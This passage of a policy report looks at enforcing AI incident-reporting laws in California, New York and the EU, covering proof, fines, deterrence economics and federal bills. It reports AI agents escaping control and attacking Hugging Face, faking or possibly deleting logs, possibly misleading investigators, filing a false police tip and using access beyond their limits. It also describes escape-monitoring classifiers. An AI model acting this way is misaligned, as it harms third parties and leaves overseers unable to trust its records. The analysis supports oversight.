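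These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. Still, the investigation got OpenAI to admit how often it had lost control of agents, although the state says the company refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Mission Local reports that members of Congress, who asked for key records without the same legal force behind their requests, got very little.

### What an enforcer has to prove

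To penalize a company for not reporting, the state has to show that an incident happened, that it met the reporting threshold, that the company's AI was responsible, that the company knew, and when it found out. The state may lack evidence for any of these.

On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of its software store while fixing the security flaw that had let agents take over the store. OpenAI says the switch erased every message that agents had left on the earlier board. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the switch and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. Nothing public suggests that the company meant to destroy evidence.

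The later records also have problems that a defence lawyer would exploit. Most of the transcripts the investigators reviewed lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' isolated environments had reset. About 7% contained faked actions. These were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out that some agents had edited or deleted logs without leaving a trace.

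American courts generally expect companies to preserve evidence once they can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. Before then, a company can usually delete old logs as a matter of routine. GovAI therefore recommends that the law specify what data developers must keep. To support a case about late reporting, that data would need to include the alerts staff received, what they did about them, and the agents' transcripts. One model is the EU AI Act, which will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, though it sets no such period for general-purpose models.

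The company is the first to classify an incident, which makes it harder to prove that the incident met the reporting threshold. An engineer can record the same event as a breakout, a misconfigured sandbox or a model cheating on a test. The label doesn't bind a court, but it determines who inside the company reads the record and whether anyone checks if the law requires a report.

Sean McGregor, founder of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that many companies collect bug reports, user complaints and notes on model flaws, which partly serve as incident records without mentioning harm. An enforcer would also need the model's written reasoning for incidents in California's deception category. OpenAI treats much of that reasoning as a trade secret and limited the investigators to publishing thirty verbatim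 excerpts.

The next difficulty is showing whose agent it was. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly through a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider. Anyone tracing that traffic would probably have reached Modal's customer before OpenAI. Hugging Face and OpenAI became certain that the agents were OpenAI's only when they compared evidence, which required OpenAI's cooperation.

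GovAI proposes making agent attribution more reliable. One version would attach an identifier to everything an agent sends to the internet, so that an authority could ask the developer which test the traffic came from. Agents that fake their own logs might also forge an identifier, so the developer's network would have to add it. Even then, traffic from an agent that got out by an unexpected route might lack one.

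Neither California's law nor New York's specifies whose knowledge counts when proving what the company knew. In a banking precedent from 1987, a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash transactions. The trial judge had told the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them, even if no one employee had all the facts. Other courts have been wary of using that reasoning to prove intent. But under the rule from the bank's case, OpenAI could not escape a reporting duty by showing that one team saw the message board and another saw the alert.

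Lawyers can make evidence of an unreported incident harder to get. McGregor explains that companies avoid writing honest accounts of how an AI system caused harm because a plaintiff's attorney would want to find them. He advises companies to have in-house counsel turn what they learn from incidents into engineering requirements without increasing their liability. This may make products safer, as he intends, but it could also put the only candid account of an incident under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice.

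Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so an investigator can still question the engineers and demand the logs. Hiring a lawyer doesn't automatically protect a technical report either. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's analysis of its data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. Privilege is therefore most damaging to a case when the original records no longer exist.

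An otherwise strong case can fail if it can't be shown when things happened. OpenAI's transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each agent, so the investigators had to reconstruct when individual actions took place. For a reporting deadline, it matters more when people read alerts and messages. According to California's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. That could be true of the company's leaders even though one team had seen the warning signs in May, so the deadline depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's.

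### Companies that do not look

Anthropic's disclosures in October show how long an incident can go unnoticed even at a company that is searching for problems. On 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached detectives.

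*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police complained Anthropic had left them uninformed for months. But *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), citing TechCrunch, says Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover what had happened. If so, most of the delay came from Anthropic not noticing the incident, and it told the police within about three weeks of finding out.

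Five days after the tip, Anthropic began the large transcript review that uncovered its three break-ins. That review covered cybersecurity tests, and the Philadelphia form came from a different kind of task, so even a careful search in July would have missed the form.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessing data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact, and that it notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It did not name the organizations, partly at their request.

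Probably none of this met California's reporting threshold. If it had, the 15-day reporting period would have started when Anthropic discovered the incident, so a tip sent in July might not have required a report until October. A duty that starts at discovery gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. It also falls most heavily on the developers with the best monitoring, since they find the most incidents.

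Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, one of several legal responses to deliberate ignorance, a court can treat a person as knowing a fact they took care not to learn. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the person must believe that the fact very probably exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. This test would cover an executive who ordered staff to stop reading transcripts after a warning, but not one who simply never paid for monitoring.

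A constructive knowledge standard also counts what a company should have known. The federal rule on breaches of health data treats a breach as discovered on the first day that any employee other than the person who committed it knows of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Applied to AI, this rule would stop a company from arguing that its executives were never told, and it would also cover a company that hadn't looked for incidents. New York's "reasonable belief" standard is narrower because it doesn't cover a developer that never gathers the facts.

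One obvious objection is that any transcript looks easy to find in hindsight. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic had to search that many records to find four cases in which models had reached the open internet. No human team could read them all, and a court would have little basis for deciding what diligence required.

A monitoring requirement like the one OpenAI requested from California would help because companies would know in advance what they have to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an example of such monitoring. A classifier checks tests as they run for escape attempts or unexpected internet access. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Other automated monitors search transcripts afterwards. A law could require both, along with a record of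 every alert and how staff dealt with it. A company that missed an incident would then have a defence if it had met the standard, but not if it had turned the monitors off.

Automated monitoring is unreliable. When Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts, the agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often accepted the attackers' view of their own actions. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum standards for risk assessments. Similar standards would be useful for monitoring, because a developer required only to have monitoring could install a poor system and learn very little from it.

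### Enforcement in California so far

The clearest public accusations under SB 53 concern safety frameworks rather than incident reports, and have come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. In February, it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with "high" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it said this model could not do. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for that ability.

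In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law at least three times over the year. In a framework published in May, OpenAI had promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the safety documents for OpenAI's major releases since then, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law.

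This allegation looks stronger than the February one because it depends less on how to read an ambiguous sentence. It is also relevant to incident reporting, because a published loss-of-control rating could serve as the baseline that California's deception category lacks.

The watchdog could bring these complaints because SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks. Outsiders can't check incident reports the same way, which is partly why Bauer-Kahan could say in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. She also told the hearing that no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when the law passed, so a lack of reports to the emergency office would not prove a violation.

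Neither complaint is known to have led to a penalty. In February, the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The state sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, but the caption of its complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. An attorney general who doubted that the attack was reportable would have had good reason to choose laws that apply whether or not it was.

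Agencies may also lack the means to investigate. Arnold and Llerena warn that states often don't have the resources or expertise to deal with AI risks to national security. In the Hugging Face inquiry, three specialists spent six days on site and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the evidence, and could not rule out that it had misled them. A state office would need a budget for this work and access to another company's model.

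Detection is harder still when the developer is abroad or has released its model's weights for anyone to download. California may struggle to enforce a subpoena against a company with no staff or assets in the United States. The transcripts from a downloaded model belong to whoever runs it, and the developer may never see them. SB 53 puts the duty to report on the developer, so whoever has the evidence may have no duty to hand it over. Wiener told Mission Local that many freely available models come from overseas and that nobody fully understands how they behave.

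## Fines for not reporting, and when they change a company's choice

It is hard to prove that a company hid an incident, and the fines in the American states are small. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for failing to file a report. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face this fine, so it is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any of them, and at most 0.01% for a company with revenue of $10 billion.

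The European Union can impose far larger fines. But a company also weighs other consequences when it decides whether to report, and even a very large fine may not persuade it to report if it is unlikely to be caught.

### The fines in force or enacted

The California Legislature tied the amount to the severity of the violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

The March 2026 amendment to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. The limits in the amended text (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill 8828*, 2026) now match those in Illinois's law (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 0538*). Both states will fine only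 large developers, and neither law gives victims a right to sue over a violation.

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. For models on the market before August 2025, this power begins a year later, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

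The Commission must show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It can impose a fine of the same size on a provider that gives misleading or incomplete answers to a formal request for information. A company that has hidden an incident therefore risks a second fine if it keeps hiding it when the Commission formally asks.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. A company about to launch a model might fear this more than a fine. Fines take longer because the Commission must first send its preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to respond.

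*Article 99* (2024) of the European Union's AI Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching a list of duties, but the list omits the Article 73 duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. A provider might still face such a fine indirectly, because one of the listed duties is to have a quality management system that includes a procedure for reporting incidents. National governments also write their own penalty rules under the Act.

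In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) closed this gap for some companies. It added *Article 75c*, which lets the AI Office fine the companies it supervises for breaching any part of the Act that applies to them, listed or not. An independent guide, *EU AI Act penalties enforcement*, explains that the AI Office supervises most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

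### What counts as one violation

None of the three state laws defines what counts as a single violation. The most natural reading is that one unreported incident is one violation, whether the report is a day late or a year late. A court could treat a long delay as more severe, but it could not impose more than the maximum fine.

Under the New York and Illinois laws, a large developer that fails to file a statement identifying its owners and contacts can owe $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. A court would probably infer that the legislatures deliberately left out a similar daily fine for failing to report incidents. Congress, by contrast, made a breach of the rules on reporting rail accidents a separate violation for each day it continues, under Counsel Stack's *49 U.S.C. § 21302*.

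A developer that conceals one incident can still commit several violations. California can also fine a large developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. It can fine the developer for a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk too, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that missed the reporting deadline, ignored its own response plan and assured the public that its models were under control might therefore have committed three violations, for a maximum fine of $3 million.

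From 2027, the same conduct could break the law in all three states. Fines for three violations in each state would total at most $9 million if every one counted as a first violation. The maximum would be $17 million if New York and Illinois treated the second and third as "subsequent" violations, which carry fines of up to $3 million each. Neither state's law makes clear whether a violation is subsequent only if a court has already penalized an earlier one.

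### When reporting costs less than silence

Suppose that a company has found an incident it must report. Let R be what disclosure will cost it in lost customers, lawsuits and delayed work, and let K be the cost of preparing the report. If the company stays silent, it loses nothing unless someone finds out, which happens with probability p. It then pays a fine, F, and suffers other losses, C. These include whatever the incident would have cost anyway once it was public, plus any extra damage from having hidden it. A company that cares only about its expected costs will report when

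R + K < p(F + C)

In a hypothetical case, reporting costs the company $20 million in total (R + K), and exposure of the concealed incident would cost it $30 million (C) before any fine. With no fine, the company would report only if it thought the chance of discovery (p) was above about 67%. California's maximum fine of $1 million would raise the expected cost of silence to p times $31 million, which lowers that threshold only to about 65%.

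If the chance of discovery is 10%, reporting is cheaper than not reporting only when the fine exceeds $170 million. This threshold is (R + K)/p − C, which rises steeply as discovery becomes less likely.

| Chance of discovery | Fine above which reporting is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 50% | $10 million |
| 25% | $50 million |
| 20% | $70 million |
| 10% | $170 million |
| 5% | $370 million |
| 2% | $970 million |

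Either doubling the chance of discovery from 10% to 20% or halving the cost of reporting lowers the fine needed by $100 million. An authority that can't raise its fines can therefore still change companies' choices by inspecting more of them or making reporting less costly.

Confidentiality is one way to make reports less costly. Reports to California are exempt from its public records law, so customers may never learn of them, and the cost of reporting, R, could be well below that of a public announcement. With a $1 million fine and a 10% chance of discovery, the company in the example would file any report that cost it less than $3.1 million. A confidential report of a minor incident might cost less than that, but a report that could lead to a lawsuit by the Attorney General probably would not.

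The formula overstates how well fines deter in one respect, because the state may lose its case even after the incident comes to light. If the state wins only half the time, the fine needed at a 10% chance of discovery doubles to $340 million. If the incident falls below the reporting threshold, as a California official said of the Hugging Face attack, the expected fine is close to zero whatever the maximum.

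The formula also leaves out timing. Disclosure hurts a company now, while exposure may come years later, and a company about to raise money or launch a product may care far more about the next few months. However, many companies obey a clear legal duty without calculating whether compliance is cheaper. The executives who decide may bear few of the company's costs themselves, so they may not choose what is cheapest for it.

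### Companies that have already missed the deadline

Large fines can discourage companies that are already late from reporting. Such a company cannot report without admitting a violation, so the fine adds to the cost of coming forward. A $1 million fine barely matters. With a $170 million fine, however, reporting late would cost the company in the example $190 million, while silence would cost it $200 million times the chance of discovery. It would report only if it thought discovery was more than 95% likely.

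A fine large enough to make companies report promptly could therefore keep a company that misses the deadline from ever reporting. This is a realistic problem for AI developers, because their staff may take weeks to understand what they have seen, and the deadline may have passed by the time executives learn of an incident.

Setting a lower fine for late reports than for no report would encourage companies to report late rather than stay silent. For example, if the fine for concealment were $270 million and the chance of discovery 10%, silence would cost the company an average of $30 million. It would then be willing to report late if the fine for lateness were below $10 million. The state laws allow for this only by tying the fine to severity, and a company can't know in advance how much a late report will reduce its fine.

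### Lower penalties for companies that report

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell concluded that the law should fine people who report their own harmful acts slightly less than they would expect to pay, on average, if they kept quiet.

For example, if an offender faces a $100 million fine and a 10% chance of getting caught, silence costs $10 million on average. The state should therefore set the fine for offenders who report themselves at just under $10 million. People deciding whether to risk causing harm still expect to pay about $10 million, so the lower fine hardly weakens deterrence. But the state no longer has to spend money finding those who report, and they pay a moderate fine they can plan for instead of facing a small chance of a ruinous one. Robert Innes added in *Remediation and Self-Reporting in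 Optimal Law Enforcement* (1999) that people who report can start repairing the damage at once, which is especially valuable if the harm is still spreading.

The discount for reporting has to be much larger than you might expect. In this example, halving the fine for anyone who reports would replace an average cost of $10 million with a certain cost of $50 million, so hardly any offender would report.

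Leniency is harder to apply to AI incidents because the state can't waive the losses that come from customers and private plaintiffs. The company in the earlier example would lose $20 million by reporting and $30 million if exposed. With a $100 million fine for not reporting and a 10% chance of discovery, silence costs it $13 million on average, so it would stay silent even if the state promised not to fine it for the incident itself. Leniency works here only if the penalty for silence is also heavier, discovery is more likely or reporting costs less.

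Kaplow and Shavell were also writing about penalties for the harmful act itself. The state AI laws mostly fine a company for what it fails to disclose or carry out, so an incident reported on time is not in itself a violation. But the report may reveal a violation, such as a failure to follow the company's safety framework, and SB 53 doesn't guarantee a lower fine for violations disclosed this way.

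European law comes a little closer to the economists' advice. According to *EU AI Act penalties enforcement*, authorities setting fines under Article 99 must consider whether, and how fully, the company itself reported the infringement. Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, does not explicitly list this factor, though the Commission must consider providers' commitments under a code of practice. Under either article, a company does not know in advance how much an honest report will reduce its fine.

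### Penalties that discourage companies from looking

A company can report only what it has found, and Jennifer Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) showed that penalties can give it a reason to find less. Arlen considered companies that are liable for their employees' crimes however hard they try to prevent them. Monitoring deters some crimes because employees fear getting caught, but it also produces evidence of the remaining crimes, which makes the company more likely to be punished. If the second effect is larger, a company that monitors its staff pays more than one that doesn't.

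In a hypothetical example, a company that doesn't monitor has ten violations a year, each with a 10% chance of leading to a $100 million fine, for an expected cost of $100 million a year. Monitoring cuts the number of violations to five but raises the chance of a fine for each to 40%, so the expected cost doubles to $200 million.

Monitoring helps an AI developer prevent incidents mainly by showing engineers what to fix, since a model may not respond to the prospect of punishment as an employee would. It creates the same problem with evidence as monitoring employees does, because SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident only after discovering it.

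Higher fines for non-reporting make this worse. In the example with a 10% chance of discovery and a $1 million fine, a company that finds an incident can hide it at an average cost of $3.1 million. If the fine rises above $170 million, reporting the incident, which costs $20 million, becomes cheaper than hiding it. The company then has a reason to report, but finding an incident now costs it more than six times as much.

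Developers would still have commercial reasons to monitor their models for misbehavior, and an incident they miss can do more damage later. Anthropic reviewed its old test runs in July although it faced no fine for not doing so. But a large fine could change how often and how widely a company searches for incidents, in ways that outsiders would find hard to see.

Arlen and Reinier Kraakman proposed a layered system of penalties as a solution in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). Every company would pay some penalty for misconduct, so that it still had a reason to prevent misconduct, but a company that failed to monitor, report or cooperate would pay much more. The extra penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the liability that monitoring creates.

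For AI, this would mean a separate fine for inadequate monitoring, which a regulator could impose even if it never learned of an incident. If the monitoring standard were vague, a company that monitored in good faith could not be confident of the lower penalty and would again have less incentive to look for incidents. This is another reason to set specific rules.

### Evidence from environmental law

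Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used its Audit Policy to reduce penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own environmental violations. A company that meets all nine conditions, including disclosure within 21 days of discovery, avoids the entire punitive part of the penalty, though it may still have to pay back whatever it gained by breaking the law. If it meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic audit or compliance system, the EPA reduces the punitive part by 75%. The policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm.

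In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel used records of these disclosures to study which facilities came forward. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both results fit the formula, because recent enforcement makes a company think discovery is more likely, and immunity reduces the penalties it faces if it reports.

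The study was observational, so the link with enforcement may not be entirely causal. Regulators tend to inspect facilities they suspect of breaking the rules, and those facilities may have more violations to report. Statistical controls can remove only part of this problem.

Disclosure is also of limited use if the company carries on as before. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied which US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to do so when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also more likely when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

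Close surveillance was associated with better behaviour, but commitments made under threat tended to be weaker, which complicates the case for bigger fines. This may be because companies that only want to escape a penalty do the minimum, though the threatened companies may also have been worse to begin with.

Toffel and Short then examined whether regulators were right to trust companies that disclosed their own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that regulators shifted inspections away from these companies' facilities, and that the facilities improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Fewer inspections reward disclosure at no cost to the state, and companies in this programme seem mostly to have deserved the reward.

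These results only partly apply to AI. The EPA's programme rewards companies for reporting violations voluntarily, whereas the state AI laws punish them for missing a required report. Environmental inspectors also know what they are looking for and visit facilities regularly. California's emergency office has no comparable inspection programme for AI developers, so it can't offer fewer inspections as a reward, and developers have little reason to expect one. If the environmental evidence is a guide, California would probably gain more from inspections than from a moderately higher fine.

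### Fixed, escalating, daily and turnover-based fines

A fine's design matters as much as its headline amount. The table below applies several designs to a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion that conceals an incident for 90 days after the deadline. The calculations use the same illustrative costs of $20 million for reporting and $30 million for exposure, the maximum fine, and an exchange rate of one euro to one dollar.

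| Design | Maximum fine | Chance of discovery above which reporting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, as in California | $1 million | 65% |
| Escalating, as in New York and Illinois, for a later violation | $3 million | 61% |
| Daily, at $100 a day | $9,000 | 67% |
| Daily, at a hypothetical $1 million a day | $90 million | 17% |
| 3% of turnover, as in Article 101 | $300 million | 6% |

Fixed fines are predictable and simple to apply, but they are the same for a company with $500 million in revenue as for one with $50 billion. The larger company probably has more to lose from disclosure, so a fixed fine is less likely to persuade it to report.

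Turnover-based fines grow with a company's sales, so they work badly for a developer with billions of dollars in investment and hardly any sales. The state laws would not fine such a developer at all. The European maximum fine is never below €15 million, which partly solves this problem. But even with a fine of that size, the company in the example would report only if it thought discovery was at least 44% likely. A fine based on spending on AI development would work better for such companies.

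The 6% figure also depends on the Commission imposing the maximum fine. The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate, and the Court of Justice can reduce or cancel it. A company might reasonably expect to pay a small fraction of the maximum for one late report, especially in the first cases.

Daily fines give a company that has missed its deadline a reason to report today instead of next month, but only if the daily amount is large enough for the company to notice. Under a federal provision published on GovInfo, a rail carrier that fails to make a required report owes $100 for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a full year of not reporting costs it $36,500.

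Large daily fines make it more important to establish when a company knew about an incident. If the Hugging Face incident had been reportable in California, the deadline could have been about 10 June or 4 August, depending on whether one internal team's knowledge counted as OpenAI's. At $1 million a day, the difference between those deadlines would have been $55 million in fines. A law with daily fines therefore needs a clear rule about whose knowledge starts the reporting period.

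The European Union's new daily payments, by contrast, can be used only to make a company obey an order, answer a request or submit to an inspection. Under *Article 75c*, the AI Office can charge up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion. The charge starts on a date set in the AI Office's decision, so it doesn't cover the months before the incident came to light. The payments can therefore help get answers from a company already under investigation, but they are much less useful for deterring concealment. They apply to AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, while a missed report about a general-purpose model falls under Article 101, which provides for fines but sets no daily rate.

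Escalating fines punish repeat offenders more heavily, which makes sense if a company's first failure to report is often a mistake but is probably company policy by the third. But they do little to deter a company from concealing its first incident, and a company that hides one may still face only the lower maximum when the state discovers a second. Even the higher maximum is only $3 million in New York and Illinois.

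Fines for not reporting don't apply to incidents below the reporting threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Gomez and colleagues, who found no mechanism in SB 53 or the EU AI Act for adding together related incidents that are individually too small to report. A developer could have dozens of such incidents with the same cause and owe no fine for reporting none of them.

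Companies will spend more to contest very large fines, and regulators may hesitate to seek them. Such fines also make over-reporting more likely, so a legislature that wants to raise its fines should first make it easier to tell which incidents must be reported.

### What the federal proposals would change

Congress has not passed a general requirement for frontier developers to report AI incidents. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

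The FRONTIER Act has the most developed reporting rules. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July would have given developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. It counted a loss of control as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. It would also have overridden state incident-reporting laws and their fines.

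The July bill's strongest sanctions were tied to a new emergency power that would have let Commerce suspend a model posing an imminent catastrophic risk. Penalties ran up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, and wilful violations carried criminal liability. But Commerce would have had to learn of the danger first, and the bill gave it no authority to subpoena documents about an incident, so a developer that stayed silent might have avoided the emergency power altogether. Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version leaves stronger state laws in place, which would preserve their fines, and sets no binding federal safety standards.

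Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A company could then have much more to lose by hiding an incident, because a regulator that discovered the concealment might delay its next product, and a few months' delay could cost more than any of the state fines. But reporting an incident could also delay approval. The requirement would encourage reporting only if the regulator treated a disclosed incident more leniently than a hidden one, and developers believed that it would.

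The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would probably do more than anything in the state laws to raise the chance that unreported incidents are discovered. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability would make an incident more expensive for a developer if it is exposed, but also if the developer reports it, because a report may tell the victims whom to sue. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

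Representative Nathaniel Moran has drafted a narrower bill. According to Collab365 Spaces' *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures*, developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, and the department would alert Congress to the most serious cases within 48 hours. The draft does not detail a penalty for failing to report. Without a penalty, the company in the illustrative example would report only if it thought discovery was more than 67% likely. The quick alert to Congress might make it more reluctant to report, since more people would learn of the incident.

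State fines could still enforce a federal reporting duty that carried no fines of its own. Under SB 53, California's emergency office can let developers comply by meeting a federal reporting standard at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses this option and then misses a federal report violates SB 53, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million. New York and Illinois have similar provisions. Moran's seven-day deadline is stricter than California's 15 days, but it would probably not satisfy the other two states, which allow only 72 hours.

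## What carmakers, device makers and data holders paid for not reporting

No frontier developer is known to have paid a fine for failing to report an AI incident, so evidence on how such penalties work must come from industries with older reporting duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned before SB 53 became law, drew on some of the same industries, including transport and cybersecurity. One of the older cases involved an AI system, a driverless taxi that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street.

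### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles since June 2021. Its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) covers fully automated driving systems, such as those in driverless taxis, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. NHTSA served the order on 108 companies and gave them 24 hours to report a crash, according to Inside Global Tech (2021).

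PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* explains that a company must report a crash if its system was engaged in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash had one of several listed results, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an air bag going off. The company doesn't have to decide whether its software caused the crash. The 30-second rule still requires a report when the system hands control back to the driver just before impact.

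NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, only moved reports to a web form. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), the second took effect in May 2023 and added a five-day deadline for some crashes involving fully automated systems. The firm also notes that NHTSA had used the reports to encourage several voluntary recalls.

The third amendment, in force since June 2025, gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. It also ended the requirement to report some Level 2 crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle needed towing. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, objected that the new version left out useful reports and did little about companies that under-report. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to run the programme for three more years.

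### Cruise, October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

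In January 2024, Cruise (2024) published an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that it and GM had hired. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. One of them had raised it in a company chat at 3:45 that morning. But senior staff were preoccupied with news stories that blamed the taxi for the whole accident, and concentrated on showing that the human driver had hit the woman first.

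Cruise planned to play regulators a 45-second video that showed the dragging, and expected them to ask about it. Its staff did not mention the dragging to NHTSA or to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage the department saw ended when the taxi first stopped. Quinn Emanuel could not be certain which version Cruise had played.

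Cruise's written reports were incomplete too. NHTSA's form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but the report Cruise filed on 3 October left out the dragging, and so did a follow-up on 11 October. A paralegal filed the follow-up, and nobody had told them to add the dragging, according to software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the investigation. Cruise corrected its account on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. NHTSA later penalized Cruise for the omission, even though Cruise had given it the full video on 3 October.

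Cruise had little chance of keeping the dragging secret. City officials watched the full video on 3 October without technical trouble and asked about what they saw. Forbes reported the dragging three days later, citing a local politician, and the DMV says it found out from another government agency.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers without a driver, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reports. Chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned in November. Cruise fired nine executives, according to Lincoln Daily News' *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise*, and laid off about a quarter of its workforce, according to Fortune (2024). GM, which had spent more than $10 billion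 on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

The fines were tiny by comparison. California's Public Utilities Commission, which also licenses robotaxi services, heard about the crash by phone on 3 October but did not get a full account for another 15 days. Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. A judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days, and Claims Journal (2024) reports that Cruise eventually paid that amount. This was a large fine for the commission, which collected $175,000 in fines from all transport companies in 2022, according to SFist (2024).

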